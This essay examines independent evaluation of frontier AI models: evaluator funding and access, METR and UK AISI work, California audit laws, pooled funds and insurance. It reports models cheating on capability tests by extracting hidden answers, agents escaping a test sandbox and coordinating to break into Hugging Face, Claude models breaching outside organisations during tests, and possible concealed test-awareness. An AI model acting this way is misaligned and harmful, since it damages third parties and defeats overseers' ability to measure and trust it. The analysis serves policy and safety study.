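METR is a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do. METR (2026) assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Anthropic wrote in its summary that outside testing was consistent with its own conclusion.

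The two organisations asked slightly different questions. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. If AI let Anthropic's staff do eleven months' work in five, the pace would be 2.2 times the old one, more than double, but METR might not have called it dramatic. METR's work is useful evidence about the claim but does not certify it, and METR wrote that it had not tried to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

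METR also did not assess the model's alignment. For that, Anthropic relied heavily on an automated audit it chose itself, which puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic, which also built the model, reports that Opus 5.5 did better on this audit than any earlier model.

Anthropic published a lot of unflattering material about Opus 5.5 that a company interested only in advertising would have left out. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) without the extra safeguards that customers get, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It had also become worse at handling requests about surveillance and influence operations in long conversations. But Anthropic was willing to release the model with these weaknesses, and readers cannot learn from a system card which tests the developer decided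 not to run.

### Who lets the evaluators in, and who pays them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys how outsiders were examining frontier models as of January 2026. It draws on published work where possible and otherwise on the co-authors' own experience. Several co-authors work for METR or for Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, so they know the arrangements well but would also benefit from better ones.

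Developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of power over the terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Google DeepMind mentions outside testing but usually doesn't name the testers. Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent, and the survey reports no known outside testing of Chinese models before release. Evaluators also choose which models to test, partly based on how risky a model seems and how much they could learn from it.

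An evaluator can test a public model without its developer's help, but METR usually works with the developer. Of the 22 items on METR's list of its risk assessments, 19 were partnerships with companies. The other three concerned Chinese models.

Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as cash or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. That rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but an assessor could still hope for the next contract, as the auditors in Gujarat presumably did.

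METR takes no payment for assessing risks, though it accepts access to the models and free use of them. In one investigation, described below, it used about $400,000 worth of free computing services from OpenAI. METR used these for the investigation and couldn't keep any of the value, so they seem a much weaker inducement than a fee.

The access itself matters more. An organisation that exists to test unreleased models can't do so if developers stop inviting it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to avoid this. Under the definition used for building certifiers, METR is independent in terms of pay but not selection, because the developer decides each time whether to let it in.

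The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It doesn't need a developer's money, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Some of its testing concerns alignment, unlike METR's work on Opus 5.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research when given simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. It also examines whether the models could tell a test from real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a separate section on the institute's tests of its cyber safeguards.

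Security companies such as Irregular do narrower work, as do Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which specialize in defeating safeguards. One of the sample contracts OpenAI published uses the term "Supplier" for the assessor, which is accurate because the assessor sells testing to the company whose product it tests.

### Ten working days and a telephone line

In January 2026, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, they rarely or never got training data, the model's inner workings or even basic documents about its training. They usually had at most a few weeks for testing, and often only days. Developers sometimes changed the model during a test, or limited its use so tightly that a long test was hardly possible.

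Some evaluators have since gained deeper access. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, can reveal cheating or mention that the task may be a test. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it had shown chains of thought to several assessors, and it gave METR the raw version for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days, which is little time for an evaluator to discover that one of its tests was faulty and run it again. Still, nobody could spend as long on a model as the FAA and Boeing spent on the 737 MAX, because the model will be out of date within a year.

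The developer can usually also control what the evaluator publishes. One of OpenAI's sample contracts requires written approval before an assessor publishes research from the work. It also treats an unreleased model's outputs and the contract's terms as confidential. Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from a publicly released version, but this permission does not cover findings from a special version with its safeguards removed, which may be the most important findings.

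METR's three most recent partnerships in 2026 had different rules. Two were assessments of Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The third was an investigation of a hacking incident at OpenAI, which METR published as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| METR's work | Access | The developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The finished model and a "railfree" version, with raw chain of thought | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it |
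| Hacking incident (August) | Six days at OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 records of what agents did | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | The model, for ten working days | Anthropic could review and edit a draft, and METR signed off the final text |

METR (2026) reported in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

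There is no evidence here that OpenAI has suppressed a report, but readers can't tell whether a developer with a veto has used it. If a developer commissioned four assessments and blocked the only unfavorable one, the public would see three favorable ones. When the owners in *Hickman v Roberts* blocked the builders' certificate, the builders could go to court, but the public has no contract with an AI developer and couldn't bring such a claim.

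The arrangement for the August report was better in that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, and could state at the front whether OpenAI had removed anything important without explaining the removal in the text. METR stated that OpenAI had not, so a reader who trusts METR can conclude that any unexplained removals were unimportant.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR's best-known measurement is the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR got three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

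- If METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If it counted cheating as success, the horizon was more than 270 hours.

As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, and 60 per cent if the evaluator discards the five tasks on which it cheated. Its horizon is below 20 hours under the first method and above 20 hours under the other two, although the model did the same things in each case.

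Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible of the three, because the model didn't do what the task required. But it may underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly and cheated because it was easier. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did, though finding a hidden answer is also a skill, and perhaps a more worrying one. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, though it looks like a fair compromise. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the interval is too wide to be very informative.

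METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, citing the long-term trend in AI and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, and METR was open about its reasons. But METR's own main test had given no clear answer, and its conclusion rested partly on the developer's scores, which makes it weaker outside confirmation than it first appears.

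METR also found the cheating partly reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse. But METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* cites a finding by Apollo Research that may make the cheating less reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than the previous model, GPT-5.5, that it knew it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. A developer that had invited only METR would not have had Apollo's result to compare with METR's assessment.

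Measurement is still a problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports on evaluations of models already available to the public. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Test conditions can matter as much even when nobody cheats. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like problems that people can solve. It published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes problems to a model and returns its answers. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

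Both scores can be correct. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the other is better for measuring how well this model can do with its maker's help. OpenAI preferred the higher figure, but on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer has an incentive to prefer the lower one. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 per cent on a hacking test, a difference in set-up as large as this one could determine whether it had to provide them. The higher figure is usually more relevant to safety, because determined attackers will look for better tools.

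### Two reports on the same break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published their own 91-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

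Some of the most embarrassing news about OpenAI came from its own report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. METR and Redwood could hardly have established this, because OpenAI had excluded earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned remedies from the scope of their work.

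This case counts against the simple view that insiders hide failures and outsiders expose them. OpenAI may have been frank because its staff wanted to be, but it would have been difficult to say little when the victim was another company and two outside groups were about to publish.

The report by the outside evaluators, METR and Redwood, was much more informative about what the models had done. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's short public account, said that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels. METR and Redwood reported that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. That motive is less sinister than stealing for its own sake, but it suggests that an ordinary test can have very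 bad side effects.

The two reports overlap, but they don't fully confirm each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's work informed OpenAI's analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, so its account of its own conduct had some outside review, though from a company working for OpenAI.

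Under these terms, three people worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. Even if all three had been there every day, each would have had to read about 72 very long records a day to get through all 1,300. They relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, and described those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI had planned a visit of only two days. It invited them back twice, the second time with a fuller set of records, after they had pointed out gaps in what they had seen. That counts in OpenAI's favour, though it could have chosen not to invite them back.

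METR was unusually frank in writing that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It said its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Nobody paid them to be lenient, but they had a public-spirited reason to avoid offending OpenAI, and Murrie's experiment on forensic experts suggests that such a reason can affect even honest people's judgement.

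One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected on LessWrong that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. The criticism seems a little harsh, since OpenAI let outsiders into a live investigation when it could have kept them out, but it fairly describes what they couldn't examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry would examine whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

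### What only the developer can test

The best argument for testing by developers is that they can study a model from the beginning. They can examine it during training, watch how it behaves in daily use inside the company and test it again an hour after changing it. The model that did most to cause the July incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's staff could have studied it throughout, but an outsider who tests products shortly before launch would not have seen it. METR said OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use was one reason it was reassured about GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said an ordinary test before release could not validate that monitoring, because doing so would need deep access inside the company.

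Developers also have more computing power and more people than outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier models. METR has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research has about 15 to 20. A developer's engineers will often know better how to bring out their model's full capabilities, which an evaluator has to do to find out how dangerous it could be.

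OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, could become if someone retrained it for biological or cyber attacks. Few organisations outside the big developers can retrain a model on the scale this required, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and invited outsiders to criticise its methods over several weeks. It changed the process in response, and published its reasons for rejecting the suggestions it didn't adopt.

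This seems a sensible division of labour when a test is very expensive, but the reviewers depend on results the developer produced. They can notice a badly designed experiment, but they have little chance of noticing a wrongly recorded answer, the kind of error that repeat samples could reveal in Gujarat.

Secrecy is another reason to keep some testing inside. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone make one, and a rival could learn a lot from a model's raw reasoning. METR accepts that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and check reports for them. A confidentiality rule doesn't need to cover conclusions about risk to protect those details, since a reader can usually learn that a model failed a test without learning how to repeat the failure.

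These advantages do not make a developer a good judge of its own results. Insiders at OpenAI had the earlier warning signs, but the company, like Boeing with MCAS, did not act on them in time.

### When the outsiders' tests go wrong

Outside evaluators make mistakes too. GPT-5.6 Sol could cheat partly because METR's test environment contained exploitable bugs. Brundage and colleagues list other common faults, including tests whose answers have leaked into a model's training data and testers who lack the skill to defeat safeguards that a determined attacker would defeat. Evaluators also use different pass marks, so two of them may mean different things by "safe". A model may also be capable of worse behaviour than an evaluator finds. If an outside test finds nothing alarming, the model may be safe or the test may be weak, and a short public summary often lacks the detail needed to tell which.

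A faulty test can even do harm. Some of the tasks in the July incident were impossible because the benchmark included flaws that nobody could exploit. According to METR, most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The following month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. The halt suggests that Anthropic considered outside testing part of the risk, although OpenAI's incident began in OpenAI's own tests.

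Mishandling a test of a model's hacking skills can cause harm in a way that mismeasuring drainpipe can't, so the evaluator needs secure equipment and staff who know how to use it. A developer can fairly refuse an evaluator who lacks them. But the developer will often decide whether the evaluator is secure enough, and an unwelcome evaluator could find it hard to prove that security was not the real reason for the refusal.

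## Laws and proposals to make AI evaluators independent

If a developer refuses an evaluator access and cites security as the reason, the evaluator usually has nobody to appeal to. Two laws that California enacted in September 2026 begin to give evaluators a standing that doesn't come from the developer, though neither requires developers to give them access. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, and it must consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend one. Under AB 1405, the same agency will keep a public register of AI auditors.

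Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a legal commentary, describes California as the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Much the same questions apply to its laws and the rival proposals as to a building certifier: who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator, what the evaluator may see, who publishes the findings, who is liable if the findings are bad, and who can contest them.

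### What California counts as independence

From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. This means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The text of the law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, has four main rules about an auditor's ties to the company:

- An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
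- An auditor can't evaluate its own work, such as a control it helped to design.
- An auditor can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

The rule against auditing one's own work is stricter than normal practice in construction. The rule about jobs is weaker than it looks, because the final version of the bill lets auditors apply for a job at the company within days of finishing an audit. An earlier version would have stopped them from joining the company for 12 months. An auditor who hopes to work there has a good reason not to annoy the company during the audit.

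The law also provides that reasonable pay for an audit is not, by itself, a forbidden interest. Similarly, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated organisation may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but its pay can't depend on the results. OpenAI already makes a similar promise to its outside assessors, but they may still hope to be hired again.

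Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from one developer, a third of its income, and finds a serious weakness in a new model. Its fee for this year is safe, but the developer can hire another auditor next year, and neither law requires the developer to explain why. The auditor may satisfy both laws, but it is not independent by the definition used for building certifiers.

The agency could still ask for more, because SB 813 leaves it to write the detailed criteria. It could, for example, limit how much of an organisation's income may come from one developer. The bill requires the agency to consider whether an organisation is free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions and whether it manages its conflicts of interest. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know a lot about testing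 models, but they work for the companies that the organisations would assess.

The law gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadline forward to May 2027 by executive order. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the agency must finish its main work on the register by December 2027.

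### An audit that nobody has to commission

SB 813 does not require any company to hire an auditor, and a press release on the California Senate website calls the framework "voluntary". AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require audits. Other laws may require them. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the day after, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

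For frontier models, SB 813 relies mainly on a small advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version was much more generous. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes that version as shielding developers from liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body.

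Suppose a hospital sues a developer because the developer's AI agents broke into patient records. The developer submits an audit from March that found its safeguards adequate. The hospital replies that the developer changed the model in June and that the auditor had seen only a summary of the safeguards. The audit might have ended the case under the earlier bill, but under the law as signed, the court can hear the hospital's objections and decide how much weight to give the audit. The final version is better because the person harmed had no say in choosing the auditor and should at least be able to dispute the result.

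But a weaker reward gives developers less reason to pay for an audit. A developer might also fear an audit, because a report of a weakness that the developer then ignored could be very useful to the hospital. Developers who expect to do well are the most likely to volunteer.

People outside the company may learn little from an evaluation. A registered auditor must give the company it audited a report that lists anything within the scope that it did not assess and any important gaps in its access. This information would be very useful to the public, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Organisations designated under SB 813 must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found in a particular model.

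Outsiders also have no way to contest an auditor's honest mistake. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem. The auditor also risks referral to the state's attorney general. But if the auditor followed the rules and reached the wrong conclusion, that conclusion stands until somebody sues the developer. Neither law gives the public a new right to sue an auditor whose carelessness harmed them. Similarly, builders have usually had no right to sue careless certifiers.

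### Rules that are harder to avoid

Illinois is stricter, because its SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who can overrule a safety team, better than it suits the models, because the leading developers now release several a year.

According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations in a small trial, and certification from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers.

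Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to doing their own testing. The code has exceptions, including one for a developer that searched early and found nobody suitable. That exception is realistic, since outside evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to search hard.

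The shortage of auditors is the best argument for California's slower approach. If the state had required an audit of every frontier model from next January, developers would have had to hire inexperienced firms. A weak audit with an official label may be worse than none, because people will rely on it. But firms are unlikely to train many auditors for work that nobody has to buy. A fixed date a few years away, as in Illinois, seems a reasonable compromise because auditors would know that they will have customers.

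### What California's advisers proposed in November

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on stricter rules. The Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, published on 16 November, after consulting the state's emergency office and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main recommendations are that the state set baseline standards and that independent organisations be required to test models throughout training, development and deployment.

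This would be a big change from SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify the developers' claims.

The evaluators would also answer to state regulators. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that licensed organisations would have enough access to the models to do their work and would give the regulators their unredacted findings. A developer could then not keep an unwelcome result from everyone outside the company, although the public might still not see it.

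CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports another suggestion, that the state consider assigning evaluators itself so that developers no longer hire them. It also quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so the labs will keep working with them. METR takes no fee for assessing risks, so banning fees that depend on results won't remove this pressure.

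One of the four experts was Gillian Hadfield, a professor who developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private firms that the government licenses. In the usual version, the developer picks the firm, but a report she advised on suggests considering an alternative.

A state that assigns evaluators could have its own bias. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom points out that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. California might not want to hurt companies that employ so many of its residents. A governor who has publicly attacked the industry might instead prefer a harsh evaluator. To limit this bias, officials could decide only which evaluators are competent and then draw one at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The draw would have to be within a speciality, because an expert on viruses may know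 nothing about hacking. Even if only three organisations can test for biological risks, a random draw stops the developer from choosing the most lenient.

The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, to help fund a public computing service. This seems less sensible, because developers already have reasons to want a cheap, quick audit, and a surcharge would give them another. At 10 per cent, it would raise the price of a $5 million audit to $5.5 million. A charge on developers' revenue could raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

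None of this is binding unless the legislature acts. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on a power to shut down dangerous models. According to CalMatters, Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation, which falls short of endorsing state assignment.

### Promises by the developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could examine the internal prototypes and monitoring that a short pre-release test misses.

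An embedded evaluator risks becoming part of the team. Someone who has lunch with the developer's engineers for a year will understand their work much better, but will also find it harder to write that they have been careless. Embedding might work best if evaluators move to a different company every year or so, and if someone who has never worked at the company reviews their conclusions. However, each new evaluator needs time to learn how the company works.

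The company's power to remove evaluators matters even more. A developer that invites evaluators in voluntarily can normally ask them to leave, and is most likely to want to when they have found something serious. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that, less than a week after Amodei called for slower AI development, Newsom asked his advisers to consider legally requiring on-site evaluators. Such a requirement would address this weakness if it also restricted the company's power to remove them.

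At the end of September, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. According to Mondaq, the executives endorsed a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

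An auditor who reports to a committee of the board is more independent than one who reports to the manager responsible for a product launch. But the directors also have a duty to the company, and they may not want to pay somebody to delay its most valuable product. Voluntary promises do have an advantage over laws, because companies can start within weeks, while a legislature may take years. The arrangements companies try could also show lawmakers what is practical.

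### How much an audit can establish

An audit can mean anything from a few days of sending questions to a model to a long investigation of the whole company. To make the difference clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the audit can offer | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the developer provides | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
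| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the developer's statements and a broader look at the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | More of the company's systems and practices checked, with fewer assumptions | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the developer | Not yet |

Suppose a developer claims that it never lets an unreleased model run overnight without supervision. An auditor at the lowest level might have to take the company's word for it. With more access, the auditor could read the logs and interview the night staff. At level 4, the highest level, the auditor would need to know that nobody had deleted any logs, which is far harder. Labeling audits by level would be useful even if none reached level 4, because readers could see how much of an audit depends on trusting the developer.

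Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. A developer can change a model the week after an audit, whereas a certificate for a finished bridge can remain accurate for years. Under this proposal, the developer in the hospital example could not have used its March audit after changing the model in June if the change affected the safeguards the auditor had checked.

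The main objection to deeper access is security. Each additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods gives spies another person to bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under strict confidentiality. This would address much of the risk, and companies already show secrets to financial auditors in similar ways.

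They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, but the summary's independence may depend on whose AI it is. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on a model from the same family as the ones that took part in it. A model might overlook misconduct by related models or share their blind spots, though there is no evidence here that this one did. Using a rival company's model would avoid that problem but might send the secrets to a competitor. An openly available model running on the developer's premises could be a better choice, if it is capable enough and the auditors control how it is set up.

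Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. For example, the company should be able to point out that its model completed six steps of an attack, not seven, if the records show this, but the auditor should refuse a request to change "serious" to "moderate". Companies will often present attempts to change the conclusions as factual corrections, so it would help if auditors published a list of the changes the company had asked for.

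### A playbook for better tests

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI advises evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports and to show that the result is valid. A test might measure the most a model can do, compare several models under equal conditions or assess how well safeguards resist an attack, and each purpose needs a different set-up.

METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the higher budget. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might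 lead to restrictions. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of those samples its reasoning seemed to treat the task as a possible test of its alignment.

Much of this advice goes against OpenAI's immediate interest, since stronger testing makes its models look more dangerous. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own software for coding agents. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, as long as evaluators can also use tools that OpenAI did not build.

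However, the playbook does not cover who should choose, pay or dismiss an evaluator. A developer could follow all of it and still hire the firm least likely to ask difficult questions. Clear methods offer some protection, because an expert reader who sees that a lenient firm stopped testing at 10 million tokens can point out that an attacker wouldn't stop there. But clear methods can't help when the developer never asked anyone to test a subject.

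### Paying evaluators without letting developers choose

Auditee-pays is the default in most of these schemes. The table compares who would control the evaluator and the findings.

| Scheme | Must the developer take part? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who outside the company gets the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Nobody automatically |
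| California's November proposals | Yes | Possibly the state | Apparently the developer | State regulators |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if it is one of the largest | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | Federal overseers |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Depends on the rules that governments and customers adopt | Possibly the developer, on standard terms | Open, with alternatives to auditee-pays to explore | The public in summary, and sometimes regulators in full |

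AI Frontiers argues that letting developers select and pay their certifiers is a serious flaw. Verifiers would compete for the developers' business, and a developer may prefer an easy standard to a good one. Supporters of private verification expect this competition to produce better and more up-to-date standards than a legislature could write. Licensing is supposed to prevent lax standards by letting the government close down firms that are too lenient, but this works only if the government finds out. A verifier could pass several unsafe models before one of them caused a disaster.

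Brundage and colleagues accept that developers paying their own auditors is a problem, and call for urgent work on alternatives. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, set standard terms so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because there are so few experts, this body would probably recruit from the firms it supervises. The body might still be worthwhile, because repeating a sample of tests takes far fewer people than doing all of them.

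A pooled fund would go further. If five developers each had to pay $10 million a year, the fund could buy 20 assessments at $2.5 million each. An evaluator would lose nothing by criticising a developer, because the fund would also pay for the next assessment. The Gujarat trial used a similar central fund, along with random assignment and repeat checks.

The fund would need a legal basis, since a developer who disliked the results could otherwise stop paying. If the five developers appointed the fund's managers, they might all prefer lenient evaluators, and the companies would still influence the evaluations, only jointly. An evaluator with a guaranteed fee might also become lazy, so the fund should keep some money for repeating other evaluators' tests. With those protections, a pooled fund looks like the best available way to pay for routine assessments, though nobody has shown that it works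 for AI.

### Would insurers be better judges?

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay from its own capital when something goes wrong, whereas an auditor who makes the same mistake has usually already been paid.

Suppose an insurer sells a developer $500 million of cover for a year. It estimates a 0.2 per cent chance of a claim for the full amount, which gives an expected cost of $1 million, and charges $1.5 million. If the true chance is 2 per cent, the expected cost is $10 million and the insurer loses $8.5 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has a strong reason to hire competent evaluators and to believe them when they report a high risk. Those evaluators would be working for a customer who wants the right answer, which a ban on result-based fees cannot achieve.

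The insurer may not discover its mistake for a long time. If the chance of a claim is 2 per cent each year and the years are independent, there is about an 82 per cent chance of no claim in ten years. Until a claim came, the careless insurer would look more successful than a careful rival who charged $12 million and lost the business. Developers would choose their insurer, as they now choose their evaluators, and would be tempted to pick the one that charges the least and asks the fewest questions.

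The other difficulty is that the policy has a limit. An accident that does $20 billion of damage costs this insurer no more than one that does $500 million, so it has no financial reason to worry about the difference. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the law focuses on the losses that an ordinary policy would cover least well. An insurer also pays only when somebody can prove that the developer was liable. If a model helped an attacker and nobody could trace its part in the attack, the insurer might pay nothing.

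Governments could require much larger insurance policies or make several insurers share the risk, but insurers may not want to sell such policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from cover, which suggests that at least some insurers would rather avoid those risks. The state could try to persuade insurers to take part by promising to cover the largest losses, but this would weaken their reason to prevent those losses.

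Insurance therefore seems promising for harms that happen fairly often and cause measurable financial losses, such as break-ins at companies. Insurers could learn from each claim and charge careless developers more. For a disaster that has never happened, an insurer would have to guess the risk like everyone else, and it would know its losses were capped.
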